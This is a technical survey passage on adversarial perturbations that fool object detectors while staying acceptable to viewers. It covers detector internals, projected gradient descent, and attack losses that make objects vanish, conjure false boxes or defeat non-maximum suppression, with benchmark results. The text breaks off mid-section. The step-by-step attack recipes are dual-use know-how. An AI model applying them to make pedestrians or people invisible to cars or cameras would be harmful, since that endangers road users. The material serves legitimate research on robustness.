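# Adversarial perturbations that fool machine vision while remaining acceptable to human viewers

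## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how does an object detector read an image?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or video designed to make a vision model give a wrong output. Much of the research concerns object detectors, models that draw boxes around the objects in an image and give each box a class, such as person or bicycle, and a confidence score. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians, and surveillance systems use them to find people. A perturbation can make a detector miss an object, mislabel it, misplace its box or report objects that do not exist, while a person looking at the same image still sees what is there.

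Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) give two examples in *TOG*. In the first, a detector finds a person walking across a street in the original frame but makes a mistake on an altered copy that looks the same to the eye. In the second, a detector called SSD300 draws boxes around both the rider and the bicycle in the original photograph of someone cycling, but finds neither in the altered copy.

### Pixels, loss and gradient

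An object detector receives an image as an array of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255, so the 300-by-300 images that SSD300 takes in hold 270,000 values. Chow and colleagues limited the change in each value to 0.031 of the full range, or about 8 steps out of 255, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon).

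Choosing the changes relies on two ideas from model training, the loss and the gradient. The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. A detector's loss adds up penalties for wrong judgements about whether an object is present, for misplaced boxes and for wrong classes. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal parameters, called weights. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly, and the training program uses this rate to determine which way to adjust the weight.

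The same calculation works with the weights frozen and the pixels free to move. The gradient then contains one number per pixel value. If the number for some pixel's red value is +0.002, raising that value by one step raises the loss by roughly 0.002. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the resulting problem as

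$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, \theta, y)$$

where x is the image, δ the perturbation, θ the weights, y the correct answer and L the loss. In words: find the change that makes the model most wrong, with no single value moving by more than ε. Most algorithms for this take repeated small steps along the gradient. Chow and colleagues describe it as training in reverse.

### One frame through a detector

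Ren, He and colleagues introduced the Faster R-CNN detector in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). It is old but still a standard test case, and its stages are easy to separate. The image first passes through a backbone, a network that turns pixels into a coarse grid of features, with about 2,400 positions for a typical image. Each position responds to a wide area of the image, up to 228 pixels across in the larger of the two backbones that Ren and colleagues used. A change to the road beside a pedestrian can therefore affect the score the detector gives the pedestrian.

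At every position, the detector considers nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of about 21,600 candidates per frame. Each candidate gets an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds an object, and four corrections that shift and resize the box. In the version that Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues examine in *DetectorDetective*, at most 1,000 candidates go on to the next stage, where the detector scores each one for its class, drops those below a confidence threshold, and returns at most 100 boxes.

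YOLOv3, a faster detector, does all this in a single pass and multiplies the scores together. If a candidate box has an objectness of 0.9 and a person probability of 0.8, its confidence is 0.72, and the detector keeps it at a threshold of 0.5. If a perturbation lowers the objectness to 0.6, the confidence falls to 0.48 and the detector discards the box. A perturbation can therefore make the detector miss a pedestrian without erasing the pedestrian from the features.

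Several candidate boxes usually cover the same pedestrian, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and removes the others that overlap it heavily. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67. A shift of 40 pixels lowers it to 0.43.

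Because of non-maximum suppression, a perturbation that hides a person has to lower the scores of the whole cluster of overlapping boxes, not just the best one. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, a study of how to make pedestrians vanish from street scenes, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) point out that when the best box is gone, a neighbour that it would have removed may survive. They therefore count a person as missed only if, after thresholding and suppression, no remaining person box overlaps the true position with an IoU of at least 0.5.

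A perturbation can disrupt earlier or later stages of a detector. Vellaichamy and colleagues compare clean and altered images stage by stage. In a picture of a kite, the backbone features of the clean image highlight the kite, but those of the altered image are active all over the sky, and the detector reports cars there. In a picture of a train, the early features look almost the same in both versions. The two versions differ later, in the maps that set the shape and position of boxes, and the detector labels the train correctly but puts its box in the wrong place.

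Detectors come in three broad families:

- Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them.
- One-stage detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO series, predict boxes and classes together across the whole image.
- Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR, use a mechanism called attention to relate every part of the image to the others and output a set of objects directly, without non-maximum suppression.

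The categories of detector overlap. Winter and colleagues class DETR as a one-stage detector, and Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, present a one-stage detector that also works without non-maximum suppression, though most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on it. Dropping this step removes one target for an attack but leaves many others. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked the attention mechanism and, within a perturbation budget of 8/255, cut DETR's score on a standard benchmark from 42.1 to 0.97. The score of DINO-Swin-L, a much stronger descendant of DETR, fell from 56.8 to 1.44.

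### What the scores mean

Those scores are mean average precision (mAP), given as a percentage. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects it finds. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes. A box is right if its IoU with a real pedestrian is at least 0.5.

| Confidence | Right? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
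|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

To compute average precision, we take the precision at each correct box, count zero for the pedestrian the detector missed, and average over all four pedestrians: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. If the average precision for bicycles is 0.49, the mAP over the two classes is 0.59. If a perturbation removes the two most confident boxes, one false box and one correct box remain, and the average precision for pedestrians drops to 0.13.

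Detection scores depend on the IoU threshold, so the threshold matters when comparing papers. Many papers use only 0.5. The main score on COCO, a benchmark of photographs with 80 object classes, averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This gives lower scores than 0.5 alone because the higher thresholds require boxes to fit more tightly. The YOLO26 models of Jocher and colleagues score between 40.9 and 57.5 on this measure, so a score in the fifties is good.

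A low mAP also doesn't show how the detector failed. Chow and colleagues lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 54.89 to 0.51 by making objects vanish, and to 5.89 by filling the image with confident false boxes. Both failures are disastrous for a car maker, but they are very different for someone trying to avoid detection, because a detector that draws dozens of false boxes may still draw a correct one around that person.

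### Three things people may need from the altered image

"People can still see it" covers at least three demands, and papers often slide between them.

The strictest standard is that nobody notices the change, which is what *imperceptible* means. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer the word "indistinguishable" because it makes the comparison with the original explicit. Someone watching a live stream has no original to compare with, so this standard is probably stricter than most viewers require.

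A weaker requirement is that the change be *acceptable*, meaning that viewers may notice it but can still use the picture and do not mind. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirated pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate alters the video to get past software that looks for copyrighted streams, and viewers put up with odd cropping or an added border because they want to see the fight.

The weakest requirement is that the content stays recognisable. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person, even if the result is ugly. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an abuser who posts compromising images without the viewers' agreement and needs them to pass an automatic filter. A film under heavy static could meet this requirement even if no one would sit through it.

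The budget ε alone does not determine any of the three. It limits how much the pixel values can change, but measuring whether viewers notice or mind the change requires separate methods.

### What the maker of the perturbation knows

In a white-box setting, the person making the perturbation has the target model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients exactly. In a black-box setting, they don't know the model's internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs, perhaps only a limited number of times. Winter and colleagues add a grey-box setting, in which the person has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

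When the target model is a black box, the maker usually computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have that stands in for the target. They then hope for transfer, meaning that the perturbation also works on the target. The near-zero scores quoted so far are all white-box results, which show what is possible against a known detector, but a person who publishes a video seldom knows what software will analyse it.

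The label "black-box" can also mislead. Chow and colleagues use it for an attack that adds a fixed, ready-made pattern and needs no computation on the detector during the attack. But they trained a separate pattern for each detector, which takes considerable prior access.

### From classifiers to detectors

Attackers were evading learned filters, usually for spam and malware, before deep learning. The image version dates from December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They worked with classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they chose. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every image an ostrich after changes that are hard to see. On handwritten digits, small chosen changes reduced a network's accuracy to zero.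 Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different data.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. They computed the gradient once and moved each pixel value by ε in whichever direction raised the loss. A step the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

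*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) extended adversarial attacks from classifiers to detectors. Unlike a classifier, a detector may propose new candidate boxes on the altered image and recognise the object in those, so the researchers attacked about 3,000 candidates per image instead of the usual 300. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 72.07 to 3.36. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, which kept the size of the changes but destroyed their arrangement, the score was almost unaffected at 71.97. This control is the best evidence in the early work that the damage depends on the perturbation's pattern and not on its strength alone. The perturbations already transferred poorly between models. Those that lowered one version of Faster R-CNN from 58.70 to 3.61 lowered another, with a different backbone, only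 from 69.14 to 66.01.

### Who wants the effect

Most of the literature describes an attacker who wants a car to overlook a pedestrian or a filter to pass a forbidden image. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that attackers often need invisible changes. They describe pirates who succeed by cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen.

The person in front of the camera may also want to go undetected, which can be an attack or self-defence depending on who runs the camera. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch, a visible pattern confined to one area, that a person can hold up so that a person detector fails to detect them.

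The owner of a video stream may want people to watch it but software to extract nothing from it. Such an owner is a protector, and the reader is the automated system that analyses the video, or whoever operates it. Like the pirate, the protector has viewers who are on the same side and will forgive some visible change. But the protector must meet a much harder standard than most experiments set. Xu and colleagues count an attack on an image as successful if at least one pedestrian disappears from the detector's output. That criterion makes sense for road safety, where one missed pedestrian can mean a death. But a protector who hides one person out of five leaves the other four detectable, and a reader with a recording needs only a few frames in which the perturbation fails.

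## Why do changes that people overlook mislead machines?

When Xie and colleagues shuffled their perturbations, the perturbations stopped misleading the model, so the arrangement of the changes matters more than their strength. Researchers have several explanations for why harmful arrangements exist for almost every image. These explanations differ on whether better models will eliminate the problem.

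### Many small pushes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a very simple model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Someone who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. All the contributions then push the score the same way. With n input values, weights of average size m and a shift of ε, the score rises by

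$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 30,000 values. Suppose a linear model gives each value a weight of size m = 0.01, and each value shifts by ε = 2/255 of the full range. One shift changes the model's score by only about 0.00008, but if every shift has the same sign as its weight, together they raise the score by 2.35. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically changes by ε m √n, or about 0.014. Matching the signs to the weights therefore has about 173 times the effect of random shifts of the same size.

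If a classifier converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic formula, a score increase of 2.35, from −1.2 to 1.15, raises the probability from 23% to 76%. An increase of 0.014 from the same starting score leaves it at 23%.

Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though they shifted pixels by a large amount, a quarter of the brightness range. The one-step attack also works on deep networks, which are not linear, but which engineers build largely from near-linear parts because these are easier to train. Adding random noise during training gave almost no protection, as expected if the noise's effects mostly cancel out.

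The strict version of this account is wrong, because it requires an image and its altered copy to lie in a region where the network behaves as a single linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. A looser version is still possible, because small changes can add up even when their effect varies along the way. But it doesn't explain why people aren't fooled, since the eye also takes in a great many values. It predicts that the gap between people and machines will last as long as networks consist mostly of near-linear parts, and that sharper images won't help.

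Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also blame the number of input values, but they study all the images that a network confidently puts in one class. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes with 3,072 values per image. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels until a classifier gave a class such as "cat" a probability above 90%. The results still looked like noise to people. These images varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class by the same measure. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every point in it, so a very small change to any photograph of a dog can produce an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

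CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, has the same problem. Its sets filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a gibberish caption gave as large a set as "a photo of a bedroom". On this account, the gap lasts until those sets shrink to roughly human size. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had smaller sets, but even the most robust network's sets had about 250 dimensions. This correlation doesn't establish that shrinking the sets would cure the weakness.

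### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. A feature, in their terms, is any number f(x) computed from an image x, such as how furry the picture looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

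A feature is robust if it still helps predict the label after the worst perturbation allowed. Many useful features are not robust. They help classify ordinary photographs, but a tiny change makes them point to the wrong label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both kinds, and nothing in training favors ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

The main experiment tested whether these patterns carry real information. The researchers took a training photograph, perturbed it slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. For example, a picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They built a training set this way, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

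The experiment assigned new labels either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible dogs would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in nine classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
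| Original labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% and 11% accuracy. The networks learned to recognise real cats from pictures in which people see no cats, so the perturbations must contain something that is also true of real cats. A little visible information may leak into the random-label version, but that can't explain the fixed-rule result, because the visible content there points to the wrong answer.

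The account also explains why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar photographs will learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on a relabelled set of images made with one model, ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from this set.

Researchers dispute how much this account explains. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and mention perturbations built so that they don't transfer to other networks and a new network learns nothing from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that the cause is inside the network, which packs more features than it has room for into shared units, so the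 features interfere with each other. The patterns may also be less meaningless to people than they seem. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many of them respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

These distinctions matter to anyone using perturbations to protect images, because a flaw in one model's weights may disappear when that model is updated, while later models can still learn a pattern found in photographs generally. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most cases, the gap between human and machine vision will last as long as developers train for accuracy alone, even if they add more data of the same kind.

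### Texture and shape

A more concrete proposal is that networks rely more on texture than people do, and less on shape. A faint perturbation can change fine texture across an image without changing the outlines, so a model that relies on texture should be easier to mislead. The usual test, from Geirhos and colleagues, uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. According to the summary in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people choose the shape about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50 and similar networks choose the texture in 70–80% of trials.

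The test has serious problems. The same paper found that removing texture from the background raised an unchanged network's shape score. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) checked whether people could recognise the cues. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the standard images scored 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, compared with 0.98 and 0.80 for a new set. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dropped the forced choice and suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time. They concluded that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, rely mainly on local shape, meaning bits of outline rather than the whole figure. Newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance considerably.

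Of all the explanations, this one implies that the gap between human and machine vision could close soonest, because training can change which features a model uses. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on images that imitate how an infant's sight develops. The model's preference for shape over texture came close to the human range and was stronger than that of much larger models. But the test for this preference uses images such as a cat with elephant skin, a far bigger change than an 8/255 perturbation, so a human-like score doesn't show that faint perturbations no longer fool the model.

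### Are people immune?

All these accounts assume that the perturbations don't affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this assumption on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They computed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blur of peripheral vision. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, which is visible on a screen. Participants saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a random pattern, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it kept its strength but no longer matched the picture.

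People made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. In the cat-and-dog task, 22 of 35 participants did worse. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that, in what is apparently the same data, the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d of 0.66). On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the attacks succeeded 57–89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

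In another condition, participants saw, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They picked the targeted animal more often than chance, which is harder to explain by poor image quality.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered copies of the same picture side by side and chose, for instance, the more cat-like one, even when the picture showed something else, such as an omelette. At a budget of 2, people's choices matched the perturbation in 52% of trials in one of these experiments, where chance is 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations matched it in 85.3%. The human effect is real, since it recurred across experiments and grew with the budget, but it is small and appeared when people were forced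 to choose. When asked what a picture showed, people made few errors even at a budget of 16.

Results with odder images conflict. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate the labels machines give to patterns and television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers, and attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from cues such as colour.

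People are much easier to mislead when the perturbation comes from a robust model, meaning one trained on perturbed images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal classes. The largest total change they allowed to a picture equals roughly 20 steps out of 255 if spread evenly over all pixel values. Perturbations from a standard network hardly affected people. Those from a robust network changed about 90% of their answers, and when these targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

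Robust networks make it harder to protect a picture with perturbations that viewers will overlook. A standard network responds to patterns that people ignore, so a perturbation can mislead it without noticeably changing the picture. A robust network relies more on the features people respond to, so misleading it tends to require changes that viewers can see.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found the same thing at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their best model classified 73.71% of attacked images correctly. Three people then labelled the 2,629 images it got wrong and were right on about 64% of them. Assuming people would have got all the others right, estimated human accuracy is 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer clear or had been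 replaced by another. All three raters belonged to the research team, and the images are only 32 pixels wide, so the estimate is weak evidence of how people would perform on high-definition video.

Machine vision can also cope with changes that confuse people. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, obvious changes to images that a classifier still labelled correctly every time. A second recogniser, standing in for people, was right only about 49% of the time, and a pilot with five human participants also suggested that people struggle with these images.

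### Is the gap narrowing?

Scale alone looks like a slow way to make machine vision as robust as human vision. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how robustness grows with model size, data and computing power, and found that it levels off near 90% on CIFAR-10, about their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level with current methods would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Better training methods could change that estimate, and the researchers matched the previous record with 20% less computation.

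More accurate models have not become more human-like. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared hundreds of networks with recordings from monkeys' visual neurons. The match improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and then declined. They also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising it. A robust ResNet-50 matched these maps best, accounting for about half their variation. More accurate models did worse, partly because they used backgrounds and even watermarks. Training a network directly on the human maps made it behave more like people, so developers can avoid the drift, but only by deliberately working against it.

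The newest and most direct test of robust models is *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). It used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two robust classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6–51.3% of the time on pictures generated to target it, which is chance level. The majority choice of other people predicted a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time. In simulation, a classifier that shared human categories scored about 86%, so the design did not force the chance result.

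On the same pictures, another 17 robust models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Larger or more robust models did not agree with people more often. Robust training makes a model's classifications more stable for images close to ordinary photographs, but for other images its categories can still be far from ours.

People and machines can still disagree about many pictures, but not all of these disagreements are useful to a protector. Reznik and colleagues could generate any picture on which the classifiers disagreed. A protector has to start from a particular scene, keep it recognisable and find a disagreement among images close to the original, where robust training makes disagreements harder to find.

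## How is a perturbation computed against an object detector?

Someone who has a detector's weights can find a pattern that fools it by following the gradient in small steps until the output changes, without knowing why such patterns exist. Nearly all the methods below work this way. They differ in which mistake they cause, where they change the image and when they stop. The scores are all white-box results, and those from before 2025 were measured on detectors that have since been replaced by stronger ones.

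### Projected gradient descent

The standard procedure is projected gradient descent. TOG, the family of attacks by Chow and colleagues, uses it in this form:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[\,x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L^*(x_t)\right)\right]$$

Here x_t is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and L* is a loss that is low when the detector makes the desired mistake. The symbol Π stands for clipping the result back into the budget. One round goes as follows:

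1. Run the current image through the detector and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient for every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, and move every pixel value one step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from its original, and any value below 0 or above 255.
5. Start again with the new image.

To raise a loss instead of lowering it, the program adds the step instead of subtracting it.

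Chow and colleagues used ten rounds, a budget of about 8 levels out of 255 and a step of about 2. Suppose a pixel's red value starts at 120 and the gradient keeps pushing it up. It reaches 128 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient's sign changes. If the sign flips in the seventh round, the value drops to 126. The budget would let a value that starts at 252 reach 260, but it stops at the maximum of 255 after two steps.

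Taking only the sign of the gradient discards its size, so a value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it a lot. This makes sense because the budget limits each value separately, so moving one doesn't reduce how far another can move. The drawback is that nearly the whole image changes. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, a follow-up study by Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), found that TOG altered about 98% of pixels.

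Ten steps of 2 could change a value by 20 levels, far more than the budget allows. The extra steps let a value reverse direction when changes elsewhere in the image have altered the gradient. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (Cilloni, Walter and Fleming, 2022) instead divides the budget by the number of steps, so a value reaches its limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. In the paper's tests on 500 images, three steps worked better than one, but further steps added little. With a small budget, using more than five steps made the attack slightly weaker, perhaps because each reversed step wastes part of the budget.

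### What the loss contains

A detector's training loss already has a term for each kind of mistake. YOLOv3 scores 10,647 candidate boxes for an image of 416 by 416 pixels, and training assigns each real object to one of them. Let O be the set of candidates with an object assigned, and Ĉ the objectness score that the detector gives a candidate. The objectness loss is

$$L_{obj} = -\sum_{i \in O} \log \hat{C}_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin O} \log\left(1-\hat{C}_i\right)$$

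The first sum penalises low scores where there is an object, and the second penalises high scores where there is none. The weight λ balances the two. An empty candidate with a score of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the second sum before weighting, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 0.11.

The box loss compares the centre (u, v), width w and height h of each assigned box with the detector's estimates, which carry hats:

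$$L_{box} = \sum_{i \in O} (u_i-\hat{u}_i)^2 + (v_i-\hat{v}_i)^2 + \left(\sqrt{w_i}-\sqrt{\hat{w}_i}\right)^2 + \left(\sqrt{h_i}-\sqrt{\hat{h}_i}\right)^2$$

Because of the square roots, the same error adds more to the loss in a small box than in a large one. Making a box 10 pixels too wide adds about eight times as much if the object is 20 pixels wide as if it is 200.

The classification loss compares the detector's probability for each class c with the right answer p, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

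$$L_{cls} = -\sum_{i \in O} \sum_{c} \left[\,p_i^c \log \hat{p}_i^c + (1-p_i^c)\log(1-\hat{p}_i^c)\right]$$

The losses an attack has to target vary by detector. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (Li and Shafto, 2024) lists them for five detectors. SSD and RetinaNet have no objectness score and treat "background" as one more class, so an attack that makes objects vanish targets the classification loss. Faster R-CNN has an objectness score in its first stage and a background class in its second, and Li and Shafto attack both. Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes over several stages, has one objectness loss and three classification losses to attack.

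### Four outcomes from the same loss

During training, the loss compares the detector's output with a list of the objects really in the image. An attacker can replace this list with a false one, and can choose whether to lower or raise the loss. These choices produce four outcomes:

- **Objects vanish.** The list is empty, and the attack lowers the loss. With no objects listed, the box loss, the classification loss and the first objectness sum all drop out. What remains pushes every objectness score towards zero.
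- **False objects appear.** The list is again empty, but the attack raises the objectness loss, which pushes scores up all over the image.
- **Labels change.** The list has the right boxes with wrong classes, and the attack lowers the loss.
- **The output becomes erratic.** The list holds the objects the detector originally found, and the attack raises the whole loss. Some objects may disappear, others change class, and new ones appear.

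The follow-up study by Chow and colleagues measured all four on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 object classes. The scores are mAP in percent. To change labels, the attack targeted the detector's second most likely class.

| Outcome sought | YOLOv3 | SSD300 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 76.11 | 67.37 |
| Objects vanish | 0.32 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| False objects appear | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.24 |
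| Labels change | 3.15 | 2.53 | 2.14 |
| Erratic output | 0.56 | 0.86 | 2.64 |

These scores are similarly low, but the outcomes aren't equally useful to a protector. When labels change, the detector still draws about as many boxes as before, so a reader still learns where the objects are. The erratic version's result depends on the picture. Faster R-CNN found nothing in a photograph of two cats but reported false objects in three others. Only making objects vanish directly serves a protector who wants to hide that anyone is there.

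The attack names can also be misleading. The original TOG paper produced false objects by increasing the whole loss against the original detections, a method the follow-up study calls an untargeted attack. The later method for producing false objects increases only the objectness loss. It lowered YOLOv3's score on COCO to 1.46, compared with 5.89 under the original method.

Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label. When Chow and colleagues targeted the class to which the detector gave the lowest probability, fewer than 80% of objects received that class, though almost all received some wrong class. An attacker can also delete a single object from the list and keep the rest, as Li and Shafto did, so that the detector misses a bottle, for example, but still finds everything else on the table.

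### Dense Adversary Generation, the forerunner

TOG's main predecessor is Dense Adversary Generation, the 2017 method of Xie and colleagues. It uses only classification scores. Each candidate box t_n has a true class l_n, and the method picks a wrong class l′_n for it at random. It then lowers the sum

$$L = \sum_{n} \left[\,f_{l_n}(x, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x, t_n)\right]$$

where f is the detector's score for a class before it converts scores to probabilities. Lowering the sum weakens the right class and strengthens the wrong one in every box at once.

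At each step, the method considers only the boxes that the detector still classifies correctly. It ignores candidate boxes that barely overlap an object or have very low confidence. It stops when no correctly classified boxes remain or after 150 steps. Runs took 41 to 47 steps on average, depending on the network, and fewer than 1% of images reached the limit with correctly classified boxes left.

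Unlike TOG, this method keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's values. It scales each step so that the pixel value with the strongest gradient moves by half a level out of 255 and all the others move less. It has no fixed budget, but a run of 41 steps can't move any pixel value by more than about 21 levels.

In a follow-up study, Chow and colleagues compared the two methods on the same Faster R-CNN. Structural similarity (SSIM) is a score that equals 1 when two images are identical.

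| | TOG | Dense Adversary Generation |
|---|---|---|
| mAP after the attack (67.37 before) | 2.64 | 3.56 |
| Largest change, in levels out of 255 | 8 | 6 |
| Share of pixels changed | 98% | 49% |
| SSIM with the original | 0.862 | 0.999 |
| Steps | 10 | more than 30 |

Dense Adversary Generation did nearly as much damage as TOG with a far smaller total change, but TOG needs fewer steps and also works on one-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD. The limit on each pixel value is a poor guide to the total change. TOG changed values by at most 8 levels and Dense Adversary Generation by at most 6, but TOG moved most values to or near the limit, while the older method moved only a few that far.

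### Turning non-maximum suppression against the detector

An attack can't compute a gradient through non-maximum suppression, because it applies fixed rules, but the attack can change the boxes that go into it. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) shrinks the boxes and raises their confidence scores, so that they no longer overlap and none is deleted.

Two boxes around the same pedestrian, each 100 pixels wide and with centres 20 pixels apart, have an IoU of 0.67, so suppression at a threshold of 0.5 deletes the lower-scoring one. If a perturbation shrinks both to a width of 15 pixels around their own centres, they no longer touch, and the detector reports two people. When this happens to thousands of candidates, the output fills with tiny boxes.

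Wang and colleagues tried three losses. The first lowered the overlap of every pair of boxes directly, but 10,647 boxes form about 57 million pairs. The second shrank the boxes and also pushed their centres apart. The third only raised confidence and shrank the boxes:

$$\left(\text{confidence} - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{box area}}{\text{image area}}\right)^2$$

averaged over the boxes. This was the fastest, and it also worked best. At a demanding setting it succeeded on seven of ten images, compared with two for the pairwise version. On YOLOv3, at least 90% of the reported boxes were false even in the weakest attacks, and up to 99.9% in the strongest. These are historical results from small samples of 10 to 100 images.

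Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, use the same weakness to slow the detector down. Their loss has three parts:

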